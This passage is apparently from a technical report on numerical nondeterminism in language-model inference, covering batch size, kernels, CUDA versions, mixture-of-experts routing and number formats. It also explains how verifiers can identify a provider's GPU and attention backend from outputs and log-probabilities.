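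Cankaya's measurements also suggest that much of the difference between GPU models comes from software. He ran a prompt of 1,134 tokens through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on seven GPU products and measured the distance between the resulting internal vectors. Ten repetitions on the same product always gave identical bits. Two versions of the A100 agreed exactly, and so did two versions of the H100 and the H200, so a verifier could not have told an H200 from an H100 in this test.

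The distance between the A100 and the H100 was 0.526. Cankaya attributes all the non-zero distances to differences between hardware architectures, but two of them don't fit this explanation well. The A100 and the L40S were 0.450 apart, although their tensor cores treat 16-bit numbers identically. The A100 and the A40 were 0.496 apart, although both belong to the Ampere generation. The libraries probably chose different kernels for these GPUs. If so, a fingerprint that seems to identify a GPU may partly identify a library's choice of kernel, and updating the library could change the fingerprint.

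### How batch size changes the order of addition

A matrix library such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS contains many kernels for the same multiplication and picks one based on the shapes of the matrices. In a language model, one matrix holds the weights and the other has one row per token being processed. Adding requests to the batch adds rows, so the library may pick a different kernel.

A standard kernel divides the output into tiles and assigns each tile to one GPU processor, which computes the complete dot products for that tile. Thinking Machines gives the example of a 1,024 × 1,024 output divided into 128 × 128 tiles. That makes 64 tiles, so more than half of an H100's 132 processors would be idle. The library can instead split each dot product between two processors and add the two halves at the end, a technique called split-K. This is faster for small batches but groups the additions differently.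 For a single row, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

Cankaya compared cuBLAS with CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source matrix library, in one layer of Qwen3-4B to measure how much the choice of kernel affects the results. On an L40 GPU with 256 tokens, the two libraries disagreed on 37 percent of the entries in the first multiplication after attention, typically by one or two BF16 steps. With 8,000 tokens, they agreed on every entry of that multiplication but disagreed on 38 percent of the entries in a later one in the same layer.

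Attention has the same problem during decode, because its kernels split long key sequences. According to Thinking Machines, FlashInfer chooses the largest parts that still keep all the processors busy, so the split depends on the other requests in the batch. Caching can also change the result. As of September 2025, vLLM's Triton attention processed cached keys separately from new ones. With blocks of 32 keys, 80 cached keys need three blocks and 48 new keys need two, for a total of five. Without a cache, the same 128 keys need only four. The same prompt sent twice could therefore produce different bits the second time, because the engine reuses part of the first computation.

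### Eighty replies to one prompt

Thinking Machines used a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to generate 1,000 replies to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each 1,000 tokens long. The replies included 80 different versions, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All the replies agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

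Thinking Machines attributes the variation to batch size, which changes with server load, rather than to random thread scheduling. To test this, the company replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence because the new kernels fixed the order of addition but did not change the GPU's thread scheduling.

Changing the batch size doesn't always change the reply. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one prompt that was run through Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, both on its own and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of 8 copies, the reply diverged from the single-prompt reply at the 58th token. In batches of 32 and 128 copies, and in a mixed batch of 128, the two replies matched. One prompt can't show how often batch size changes the reply, and the matching replies may still have come from slightly different logits.

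Cankaya looked at the probabilities directly and found that, during decode, some neighbouring batch sizes (4 and 5, for example) gave identical outputs. These groups were the same for all prompts of a given length but became rarer as the text grew longer. During prefill, by contrast, the differences between batch sizes shrank as the text grew longer and disappeared above about 4,000 tokens.

Both patterns fit the way libraries choose kernels. In prefill, the number of rows is the batch size times the length of the text, so a long prompt has enough rows for the library to use the same kernel at different batch sizes. In decode, each request adds only one row, and kernels pad small batches to convenient sizes, so several batch sizes can share an order of addition. As the cache grows, the way kernels split attention starts to affect this order, and those batch sizes no longer share it.

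A verifier could use this by sending prompts of more than 4,000 tokens and checking only the first token of each reply, which depends on prefill alone. That should remove most of the influence of other users. But the threshold comes from Cankaya's test setups, where he controlled the whole batch. A live server may split a long prompt and process the pieces together with other users' decode steps, which changes the shapes again.

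The content of the other requests never affected the output in Cankaya's experiments, only their number.

### Atomic additions

The results of some kernels depend on how threads are scheduled. When many threads add to the same total, a programmer can use atomic addition, which guarantees that every contribution is included but does not fix their order. That order depends on things like memory delays and chip temperature, so two runs with the same inputs can round differently.

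Thinking Machines gives two reasons why language model servers rarely need atomic additions when generating text. A batch usually contains enough independent sums for each processor to handle its own. When it doesn't, a kernel can split a sum into parts, such as 100 numbers into five groups of 20, and add the partial results in a fixed order with little loss of speed.

In Cankaya's tests, the only true randomness came from kernels that convert integer weights back to floating point. He isolated them using Qwen3-8B quantized with GPTQ. With vLLM's Marlin kernel, repeated runs were identical. When he switched Marlin off, vLLM fell back on an older kernel that uses atomic additions, and the probabilities differed from run to run. The same model quantized with AWQ was deterministic. A verifier can't exactly reproduce the outputs of a server that uses a nondeterministic kernel, even with full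 knowledge of the server's configuration.

### Library versions and several GPUs

The developer forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0* quotes NVIDIA's cuBLAS documentation, which guarantees the same bits in every run on GPUs with the same architecture and number of processors. The guarantee does not extend across versions of CUDA, the software platform that includes cuBLAS. NVIDIA also warns that a different memory layout or number of threads can change the bits of a matrix product.

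Not every CUDA update changes the results. Cankaya found identical results on A100s with CUDA 12.8 and 12.9, and the release notes for that update list no new A100 kernels. Between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1, however, the vectors inside Qwen2.5-7B changed by 1 to 5 percent. A single BF16 rounding causes an error of at most 0.4 percent, but the differences accumulate from layer to layer. An auditor who knows the GPU and the attention backend but not the CUDA version may therefore see a mismatch on an honest server.

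Large models need several GPUs. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU computes some of the layers and passes the result on. Cankaya found that this leaves the bits unchanged, as expected, since it doesn't split any sums. In tensor parallelism, the GPUs share each layer, and every GPU computes part of each dot product. The GPUs then add their partial results, an operation called all-reduce. Zhang, Ding and colleagues point out in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) that the number of GPUs can therefore change the output even under greedy decoding.

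Communication software can also affect the result, because it sets the order in which values from different GPUs are added. Fireworks AI, a company that serves open-weight models, compared two ways of adding results from eight GPUs. NVIDIA's communication library NCCL passes partial sums around a ring and starts each section of the vector at a different GPU, so it adds the first section in the order 0, 7, 6 and so on, and the second in the order 1, 0, 7 and so on. A kernel from FlashInfer adds every section in the order 0 to 7. A server that uses FlashInfer may therefore differ from a FlashAttention server in operations other than attention.

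Some kernels combine the all-reduce with the normalisation step that follows it, to save time. The combined kernel distributes the numbers among its threads differently, which changes the order of addition in the normalisation.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models are mixtures of experts. In each layer, a small component called the router scores a set of subnetworks, the experts, and sends each token only to those with the highest scores. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router selects, and the token then goes through different weights. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes this as a problem for training, where one engine generates text and another computes the updates. The two engines can select different experts for the same input, which increases the difference in their outputs. *Stabilizing MoE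 Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) records the first engine's selections and applies them in the second.

The way a program combines the experts' results also matters. Fireworks AI found a large discrepancy between its own version of a Qwen3.5 model and the reference version in the Transformers library. The reference rounds each expert's contribution to BF16 and adds the contributions in BF16. Fireworks kept all eight contributions in FP32 and rounded once at the end, which should be more accurate. It measured the discrepancy with a variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, and got 0.005 for text and 0.296 for images. It tries to keep this value below 0.001. When Fireworks replaced only the expert layers with the reference version, both values fell to zero. A verifier thus has to copy the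 provider's rounding, because even a more precise calculation can make the match worse.

Mixture-of-experts models are sensitive to rounding, but this does not make them random. Cankaya tested three of them with texts of about 120,000 tokens, divided among several GPUs, and repeated runs gave identical probabilities. A fourth, Kimi-K2-Thinking, varied between runs because of its integer weights. Other users' tokens determine how many rows each expert multiplies, so the content of their requests could in principle affect the choice of kernel.

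### How firm is the ranking?

Cankaya roughly ranks the sources of numerical difference, with number format at the top, followed by attention implementation and then GPU model. Batch size, tensor parallelism and the difference between prefill and decode are at the bottom. Measurements in his appendix support parts of this ranking. He ran a model with one setting on one GPU, repeated the computation with another setting on a different GPU, and measured the distance between the outputs. He then divided this distance by the distance caused by changing the GPU alone. A ratio near 1 means that changing the setting adds little to the distance caused by changing the GPU.

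| Setting changed | Model | Ratio in prefill | Ratio in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression method (AWQ or GPTQ) | Qwen3-8B | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention (eager, SDPA or FlashAttention-2) | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size (nine sizes from 1 to 17) | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Marlin kernel on or off | Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Tensor parallelism (1, 2 or 4 GPUs) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | not given |

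The top of the ranking looks reliable for these models, but it is less informative than it seems because AWQ and GPTQ produce different compressed weights. The first row therefore compares two slightly different models rather than two ways of rounding the same computation.

The attention row averages over three implementations, including eager attention, which rounds its scores and weights very differently from the other two and could account for most of the ratio. The test doesn't include FlashInfer or Triton attention, so it doesn't establish that switching between two fast backends, which is what a verifier would usually look for, has a larger effect than changing the GPU.

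The evidence for the lower half of the ranking is weaker. The batch size test used texts of 10,000 tokens, a length at which Cankaya found that batch size no longer affects prefill. The decode ratio of 1.03 doesn't rule out a real effect either. If the deviations caused by batch size and GPU are independent, their squares add, and a batch effect a quarter as large as the GPU effect would give this ratio. Each row is also based on a single model and two NVIDIA GPU types, the A100 and the H100.

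The ratios apply when the verifier's GPU differs from the provider's. If both use the same GPU and software, the background numerical difference is zero, and even the smallest effect is visible.

Wimbauer and colleagues also tested whether their classifiers work at an unfamiliar batch size. They trained them on replies from batches of 32, 64 and 128 and tested them on batches of 256, with greedy decoding. For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifiers still identified the attention backend and the GPU in 97 percent of cases. For Qwen3-4B, they identified the backend in 77 percent and the GPU in 68 percent, down from 100 percent when the batch sizes matched. The drop for Qwen3-4B is large, although Wimbauer and colleagues call it marginal.

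## From rounding differences to different text

A rounding difference in attention changes a reply only if it persists through the remaining layers and changes which token has the highest logit. This is rare for any single token, but a reply has hundreds or thousands of tokens, and one changed token is enough to make the rest of the text different.

### From an attention output to the logits

Suppose two backends return attention outputs that differ by one BF16 step in one component, such as 0.5078125 and 0.51171875 in the earlier example. The layer multiplies the attention output by a learned matrix, which spreads the difference over all components of the token's vector. It then adds the result to the vector that entered the layer, which is called a residual connection.

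If the program stores this sum in BF16, the addition can erase a small difference or enlarge it. Near 3, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0156 apart, so a difference of 0.0039 is a quarter of a step. In about three cases out of four, both sums round to the same number and the difference disappears; otherwise it grows to a full step. Any remaining difference enters the next layer and affects the queries, keys and values computed there. The keys and values stay in the cache, so the difference also affects later tokens.

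Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, observed similar jumps in Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Using FP32, they changed the models' input vectors in tiny steps and recorded the vector just before the logits. Most steps left that vector unchanged, but a few made it jump. They call this behaviour chaotic and report amplification factors above a million. Each factor is the size of the jump divided by the size of the step, so it can be very large even when the jump is small. The largest total drift they report is 0.015. The same pattern appeared at a coarser scale in BF16 and a finer scale in FP64.

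In theory, differences could grow exponentially with depth. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) shows that a layer that adds f(x) to its input x multiplies an incoming error by at most 1 + ρ, where ρ is the largest factor by which f can stretch a small change. If ρ were 0.5 in each of 22 layers, the bound across all of them would be 1.5²², or about 7,500. The error would grow that much only if every layer stretched it in the worst possible direction.

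The measured growth is much slower. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) ran TinyLlama, a 22-layer model with 1.1 billion parameters, in BF16 and in FP16 and compared the vectors after each layer. The distance between them rose roughly linearly, from 0.002 after the first layer to 0.93 after the last, mostly because the vectors got longer. Relative to their length, the difference was 0.39 percent after the first layer, about one BF16 rounding error, and stayed below 1.3 percent throughout. *TTrace* (2025), a paper on a tool for finding bugs in distributed training, likewise found relative errors within a small multiple of the format's precision, even with 128 layers.

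The model then multiplies the last vector by one more matrix to get the logits. In TinyLlama, this raised the distance from 0.92 to 4.64, which Du and colleagues describe as a fivefold amplification. The relative difference, however, fell from 1.05 to 0.50 percent. The distance is larger because the logits form a longer vector, with 32,000 components. Dividing the distance by √32,000 gives a typical deviation of about 0.026 per logit. A change of number format affects the rounding in every operation, so switching only the attention backend would probably cause smaller deviations.

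### The condition for a different token

Suppose token A has the highest logit on one system and token B the second highest, with a gap g = z_A − z_B. On another system, the two logits deviate by δ_A and δ_B, so the gap becomes g + (δ_A − δ_B). B overtakes A if

δ_B − δ_A > g

The deviations must therefore reduce the gap between the two logits by more than its original size. If both logits rise by the same amount, the gap stays the same. If no logit deviates by more than ε, a gap of more than 2ε cannot be reversed. The same condition applies to every other token in the vocabulary, each with its own gap to A.

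Du and colleagues tested what decides whether a token changes, using 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. TinyLlama's replies in BF16 and FP16 differed on 59 of them. Where the replies diverged, the gap between the top two logits averaged 0.039, compared with 5.73 at the comparison tokens in the matching replies. A small gap is expected at a divergence, because a small numerical deviation can change the top token only when the top two logits are close. The vectors in the last layer are more informative. They differed no more in the diverging replies (by 1.02) than in the matching ones (by 1.14), so the size of the gap mattered more than the size of the numerical deviation.

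In 30 of the 59 diverging replies, the top two logits were exactly equal. Such ties occur because BF16 is coarse. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so logits closer together than that often round to the same value. The program then picks one of the tied tokens by a fixed rule, such as taking the one with the lower ID number.

When Wimbauer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the question about England and the 1966 World Cup, "Yes" and "No" were also nearly tied. The probability of "Yes" was 0.3775 with SGLang and FlashAttention on an A100, 0.4999 with SGLang and FlashInfer on an H100, and 0.5622 with TensorRT-LLM and FlashInfer on an H100. The logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" was −0.5, 0 and +0.25, respectively.

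On the A100 system, the lead of "Yes" over "No" is −0.5. Switching to TensorRT-LLM raises it by 0.75 to +0.25, so the answer changes from "No" to "Yes". Switching to SGLang on the H100 raises it by 0.5 to zero, which is a tie.

No two of these systems differ only in the attention backend. The two systems that run on H100s share a backend but use different engines, and their leads differ by 0.25. An observer who saw only "No" from one server and "Yes" from another could not tell which component caused the difference.

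### After the first different token

Yuan and colleagues give an example of two BF16 runs that diverge under greedy decoding. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. These probabilities imply that the logit for "know" was 0.125 higher than the logit for "have" in the first run, and that the two were practically equal in the second. The other listed probabilities also correspond to logit differences that are multiples of 0.125, so the programs probably rounded the logits to BF16. A change of one BF16 step in the difference between the two logits was enough to change the chosen word.

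Until that point, the two runs have processed the same tokens and their vectors differ only by rounding. Afterwards, one run continues from "know" and the other from "have". These tokens have entirely different vectors, which every later position can use through attention, so the model is in effect continuing two different prompts. The replies may still have the same meaning, or even return to the same wording, but nothing in the computation makes them converge. Of Du and colleagues' 59 diverging pairs, 24 ended at different lengths. The mean difference was 34 tokens and the largest was 236, with replies limited to 256 tokens.

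Du and colleagues also recomputed the diverging step from scratch, giving both formats the same preceding text. In 25 of the 59 cases, the two formats chose the same token. The original divergence may have depended on small differences that built up in the KV cache. Recomputing the text in one pass may also have used different kernels than the original token-by-token generation.

Long replies rarely match because each token adds another chance of a change. If each token has an independent chance p of changing, a reply of n tokens stays identical with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3 percent, 54 percent of 256-token replies would differ, as would practically all 10,000-token replies. In reality, changes are concentrated at near-ties, but longer replies are still less likely to match.

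### Near-ties as test prompts

When a prompt's top two logits are 5 apart, practically every correct system produces the same first token, so the answer gives a verifier no information about the backend. When they are nearly tied, systems can give different answers. Wimbauer and colleagues therefore asked models to repeat strings of unusual characters, where the correct token competes with others of similarly low probability. They also used yes/no questions, which need only one token and so reveal differences that arise in prefill. A classifier can learn to identify systems from many such answers. Near-ties also occur in ordinary text. Du and colleagues found a gap below 0.001 between the top two tokens at 0.7 to 1.4 percent of generated tokens.

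It is hard to predict which token will win a near-tie. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Islam and colleagues altered the input vectors until the top two logits were almost equal. They then varied the vectors by at most 10⁻⁸ over a fine grid and recorded the winning token at each point. The winner differed between neighbouring points about 16 percent of the time, and the grid broke up into roughly 800 separate regions. The tie was artificial, but the result suggests that a verifier can't work out from a backend's algorithm which answer it will give. The verifier has to run the backend and collect many answers.

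Near-ties are also sensitive to factors the verifier may not care about, such as batch size. Prompts with slightly larger gaps might filter out some of these smaller effects, but they would also reveal fewer differences between backends.

### Switching only the attention backend

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Luv Verma isolates the effect of the backend. He ran 256 GSM8K prompts through vLLM 0.11.0 with greedy decoding, once with FlashAttention and once with FlashInfer, and kept the other settings fixed.

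| Model | Token limit | Replies that differ | Accuracy with FlashAttention | Accuracy with FlashInfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 52.0% | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 55.1% | 90.2% | 92.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 39.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Mistral-7B | 256 | 43.0% | not reported | not reported |

When Verma repeated the Qwen3-8B run on the same backend, only 0.86 percent of the replies differed (± 0.16 over five repeats). The experiment is therefore strong evidence that switching backends caused most of the differences. The median first difference came around character 224, some way into the solution.

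Verma did not examine the values inside the model, so the experiment does not show which operation first produced a different number. Some of the differences may be indirect. If vLLM processed the prompts together, a reply that became shorter or longer would have changed the batch size for the others, which could have changed their text because vLLM's usual kernels are not batch-invariant. Reruns on one backend would not reveal this, because each reply would finish at the same step as before. The percentages come from one version of vLLM and one kind of task.

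Accuracy was low at the 256-token limit because many replies were cut off before they reached an answer, which has nothing to do with attention. At 512 tokens, FlashInfer scored 2.3 percentage points higher than FlashAttention, but that is only six more correct answers out of 256, too few to conclude that it is better. Both backends answered the same questions, so only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong count as evidence, and Verma does not report how many went each way. If six favoured FlashInfer and none favoured FlashAttention, two equally good backends would produce a result this lopsided about 3 percent of the time. With seven against one, the figure is 7 percent, and with ten against four, it is 18 percent.

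Ranking the backends would require several sets of questions and more than one task. Verma repeated a related test on five sets of 200 GSM8K questions, comparing Qwen3-8B with and without prefix caching, which reuses stored keys and values when prompts begin with the same text. On average, 46.9 percent of the replies differed, but accuracy changed by only −0.10 points, with a standard deviation of 0.66 between sets. About 1.5 percent of the answers went from right to wrong and 1.4 percent from wrong to right. The six-answer difference between the backends is larger than this variation between sets, so a real difference in accuracy remains possible.

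### Different text and lower accuracy

Other experiments also found many more changes in wording than in overall accuracy. All the results below are for greedy decoding.

| What changed | Model and test | Replies that differ | Effect on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 or FP16 (Du and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 82% | Score 27% or 28%, but 19 of 100 answers changed between right and wrong |
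| BF16 or FP16 (Du and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B, HumanEval (programming) | 73.8% | 4 of 164 programs changed between passing and failing |
| GPU type, GPU count and batch size, in BF16 (Yuan and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 99.6% | Standard deviation of accuracy 1.04 points |

An unchanged score can hide changes to individual answers, as the first row shows. The 19 percent figure is probably high because the model did badly on this test. In another run, Llama-3.2-3B used its proper chat format and scored 66 percent, and only 2 percent of its answers changed between right and wrong.

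Yuan and colleagues report more variation for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. They tested four models in twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They did not compare attention backends. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, they found "up to 9% variation in accuracy" on AIME'24, a mathematics competition. This is a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. The length of replies to the same question also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason at length and had a much lower token limit, that average was 211 tokens.

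AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On A100s, the model solved between 11 and 16 of them in BF16, depending on the configuration. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, almost every reply also diverged, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 replies to each AIME'24 problem and averaged the results, accuracy was between 54.2 and 55.2 percent in BF16 and between 53.4 and 55.6 percent in FP32. The variation on AIME'24 therefore does not mean that BF16 makes the model worse. A provider's score on a short test can differ from a published one without any loss of quality. Likewise, a verifier who finds different text has not shown that the provider is serving a worse model.

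Comparisons between whole engines are even harder to interpret. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which the GSM8K accuracy of one reasoning model varied by 16.6 points across five engines. Part of that variation came from different default settings rather than rounding.

### What FP32 repairs

FP32 has 16 more binary digits than BF16, so its rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller and far less likely to exceed the gap between the top two tokens' scores and change which one is chosen. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 13 of the 30 AIME'24 problems in every A100 configuration with FP32. On MATH500, switching to FP32 reduced the share of problems with diverging replies from more than 90 percent to 2.2 percent according to the paper's main text, or 5.8 percent according to its appendix.

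But FP32 does not fix the order of addition, so long replies can still diverge. On the hardest programming problems in the same study, 24 percent of this model's replies and 30 percent of a similar Llama model's differed between configurations. On average, the first difference came thousands of tokens into the reply.

Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 also doubles memory use and inference time compared with BF16. They propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4 percent, but it still does the arithmetic in FP32.

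Du and colleagues tried a repair that needs less compute. It recomputes only the final logits in FP32, and only when the top two are less than 0.001 apart. On GSM8K, this raised the share of TinyLlama replies that were identical in BF16 and FP16 from 41 to 63 percent and added less than 4 percent to the running time. Recomputing the logits at every token took about 2.5 times as long and gave slightly less agreement, 60 percent. The selective repair no longer helped at a batch size of 8, which makes it unsuitable for most busy servers.

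## Identifying the implementation from returned probabilities

Some providers return log-probabilities with the text on request. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each chosen token and a few alternatives. Changing the backend changes the chosen token only when candidate tokens are nearly tied, but it can change the log-probabilities at every token.

Log-probabilities also preserve the differences between logits. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

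log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The last term is the same for all tokens, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, apart from a little rounding. Sometimes these differences reveal the number format. For logits between 16 and 32, they are multiples of 0.125 if the program rounds to BF16 and of about 0.0156 if it rounds to FP16. Recognising an attention backend is harder, because two backends with the same format round to the same set of numbers.

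### Equivalence classes

Research on this kind of identification began with image classifiers. *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme, 2021) ran three of them on nine machines with various CPUs. The machines formed four equivalence classes (groups with bit-identical outputs) for the simplest model and six for each of the two larger ones.

The differences came mostly from software that adapts to the processor. TensorFlow Lite, a version of Google's machine learning library for small devices, can plan a computation on one machine and execute it on another. Schlögl and colleagues found that each plan gave identical bits on all three machines they tried. For the larger models, plans made on different machines gave different bits even when the same machine executed them.

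*Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) later tested 75 platforms and found up to 26 different outputs from one model and one input. Eleven of the platforms had GPUs, and no two of these shared an equivalence class. But 39 of the 99 GPU outputs were not repeatable. TensorFlow timed several convolution algorithms once before the first inference and kept the fastest, so a momentary delay could change the choice. One P100 GPU produced four different outputs in 33 runs.

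On CPUs, the number of equivalence classes fell from five with 2 cores to three with 16. With more cores, each core had too little work to use its widest instructions, so processors that differed only in those instructions became indistinguishable. The classes therefore depend on the workload as well as the processor.

### Inputs on a decision boundary

An image classifier returns the label with the highest score, which usually hides small numerical differences. Schlögl and colleagues got around this with boundary samples, images whose top two labels are so close that different machines give different answers. In *iNNformant* (Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme, 2021), they start from an ordinary image x and repeat the step

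xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ + c δ α sign(∇m(xᵢ₋₁))

The gradient ∇m shows how each pixel affects the model's confidence in the correct label. The factor c is −1 while the predicted label is correct and +1 once it is wrong, so the search reverses direction whenever the image crosses the boundary. The gap δ between the top two confidences makes the steps smaller near the boundary, and α is a fixed step size. The search runs on a local machine until δ is below about 10⁻⁶, then continues with gradients from the candidate machines.

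Schlögl and colleagues tried altering 400 images from each of two datasets so that the model's output would single out one of four groups of CPUs. They succeeded in 70.5 percent of attempts on a clothing dataset and 28.25 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In one example, Intel's Sandy Bridge and Ivy Bridge processors returned "Coat" and all the others returned "Shirt", with confidences within 0.0002 percentage points of 50 percent. Most of the changes were too small to see, which the researchers wanted because a provider that recognised the test images could send them to the advertised machine and process everything else on another.

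In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) construct images that a classifier labels differently depending on which of the chosen linear-algebra libraries it runs on. Their search assigns each library a different target label and follows the average of the gradients, which moves the image towards both labels until it is near the boundary between them. The search rounds the pixels to whole 8-bit values before computing each gradient, because a difference that depends on fractional pixel values would disappear when the image is saved to a file.

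The table gives the share of starting images for which the search succeeded, using FP32 and one image per batch. It covers five CPU libraries and NVIDIA's cuBLAS.

| Images | Two CPU libraries | cuBLAS and a CPU library |
|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (clothing) | 16–22% | 17–24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9–18% | 95–96% |
| ImageNet | 27–44% | 100% |

The high rates for cuBLAS reflect more than differences in matrix multiplication. Möller and colleagues found that PyTorch appeared to use the same convolution code with every CPU library but different code on the GPU. cuBLAS was hardly easier to distinguish from the other libraries on the clothing model, which has no convolutions. Similarly, a test input that distinguishes attention backends may reveal a difference in some other operation that changed along with the backend.

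### Border inputs for language models

Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, extended the idea to GPUs and language models. They call boundary samples "border inputs". For two systems H and H′ that run the same model F and currently give input X the labels y and y′, they change X to maximise

L(F_H(X), y′) + L(F_H′(X), y)

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a system gives to a label. While both systems give the same label, raising the total makes that label less likely on both, which moves X towards the boundary. Once the labels differ, raising the total lowers the probability each system gives to the other's label, so the disagreement grows. With N candidate systems, a verifier can repeat the search for each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs.

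For image classifiers, the search found inputs that separated an RTX 8000 from an A100 in five of seven number formats. It found none that separated the RTX 8000 from the RTX 2080 Ti, a closely related GPU, in any format.

For language models, the method could separate number formats after enough attempts, but Zhang and colleagues judged it unsuitable. Unlike a pixel, a token can't be changed slightly. The search represents each token as a vector with a 1 at the position of its ID and zeros elsewhere, takes a gradient step, and replaces the result with the token that has the largest entry. A small step therefore leaves the prompt unchanged, while a larger one swaps a token and can move the logits far past the near-tie. The search must also keep every layer's intermediate results in memory, which limits model and batch size.

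Language models do have border inputs, and a verifier can find them without gradients. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) sent one-token prompts to commercial endpoints three times each at temperature zero and kept the prompts whose first output token varied. This worked on up to 78 percent of 131 endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers. They attribute the ties between top tokens to rounded logits and to the normal fluctuation between identical requests. If a server always returned identical bits, the three replies would match, and the search would need a temperature slightly above zero.

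Chauvin and colleagues also prove that border inputs become extremely sensitive to changes in the system at low temperatures. The odds between two tokens are exp(g/τ), where g is the gap between their logits and τ is the temperature. Suppose τ is 0.01 and a change to the system shifts the gap by 0.05. At a border input, where the two tokens are tied, the odds go from even to about 148 to 1, which a few samples can reveal. If the gap was 5 instead, the odds were exp(500) to 1 before the change, and the same token is sampled almost every time both before and after it.

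Border inputs are used to detect that an endpoint has changed, not to identify what it runs. But they tended to recur across providers of the same model (odds ratio 2.40), with almost no such tendency across different models (1.07). A verifier might therefore find useful prompts by running an open-weight model on reference systems, then send those prompts to the provider.

### Classifying bit patterns

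Zhang and colleagues had more success with a method that needs no specially constructed inputs. It looks for patterns in the binary digits of the returned log-probabilities:

1. The verifier asks the model for 16 random words and supplies the first three. Many words fit equally well, so the top logits are close together.
2. For each generated token, the verifier records the highest log-probabilities. Several of the experiments used the top 256.
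3. The verifier splits each FP32 number into its sign, exponent and fraction and treats each part as an integer. For example, −0.75 becomes 1, 126 and 4,194,304. The next FP32 number has the fraction 4,194,305, so a difference of 0.00000006 becomes a difference of one whole unit.
4. The verifier joins the integers from four replies into one long vector and labels it with the system that produced it.
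5. A support vector machine, a standard classification method, learns boundaries that separate the vectors of different systems by the widest possible margin.

If each of the 13 generated words is one token, a vector contains about 40,000 integers. Each class needs 256 requests, or about 60,000 tokens. Unlike the gradient search, this method requires only forward passes, and the verifier can collect data from each reference system separately.

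The table shows the main results for cases where the verifier knows the model and can run it.

| Systems compared | Classes | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention or FlashAttention-2, on an A100 in FP16 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Three GPUs, two number formats, three kinds of attention | 18 | 83.9% | 5.6% |
| SGLang with two GPUs, two formats, two attention backends, two ways of dividing the work | 16 | 99.1% | 6.3% |
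| Llama-3.1-70B on four GPU types, two formats | 8 | 97.3% | 12.5% |

The first row, from Llama-3.1-8B, shows that log-probabilities can be used to identify the attention implementation when everything else is fixed. However, one of the implementations was plain (eager) attention, so this test was easier than distinguishing two fast backends.

In the 18-class experiment, the classifier recognised all nine BF16 systems every time. It did much worse on the FP16 systems:

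| GPU, in FP16 | Plain | PyTorch SDPA | FlashAttention-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 74.2% | 64.5% | 69.5% |
| A6000 | 68.0% | 65.6% | 68.8% |
| L40S | 68.8% | 64.4% | 66.4% |

Zhang and colleagues do not explain the gap between the formats. A likely reason is that BF16's rounding errors are eight times larger than FP16's, so different kernels leave larger differences in the log-probabilities. They also do not report which FP16 systems the classifier confused, so it is unclear whether it identifies the GPU or the attention backend more reliably.

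Coarse rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the SGLang experiment had no such gap, and its FP16 classes reached between 95.3 and 100 percent. That experiment is also the best evidence on the choice between fast backends, since it compared FlashInfer with Triton attention on the L40 and the A40. On four GPUs, it even distinguished running two copies of the model, each split between two GPUs, from running four copies, each on its own GPU.

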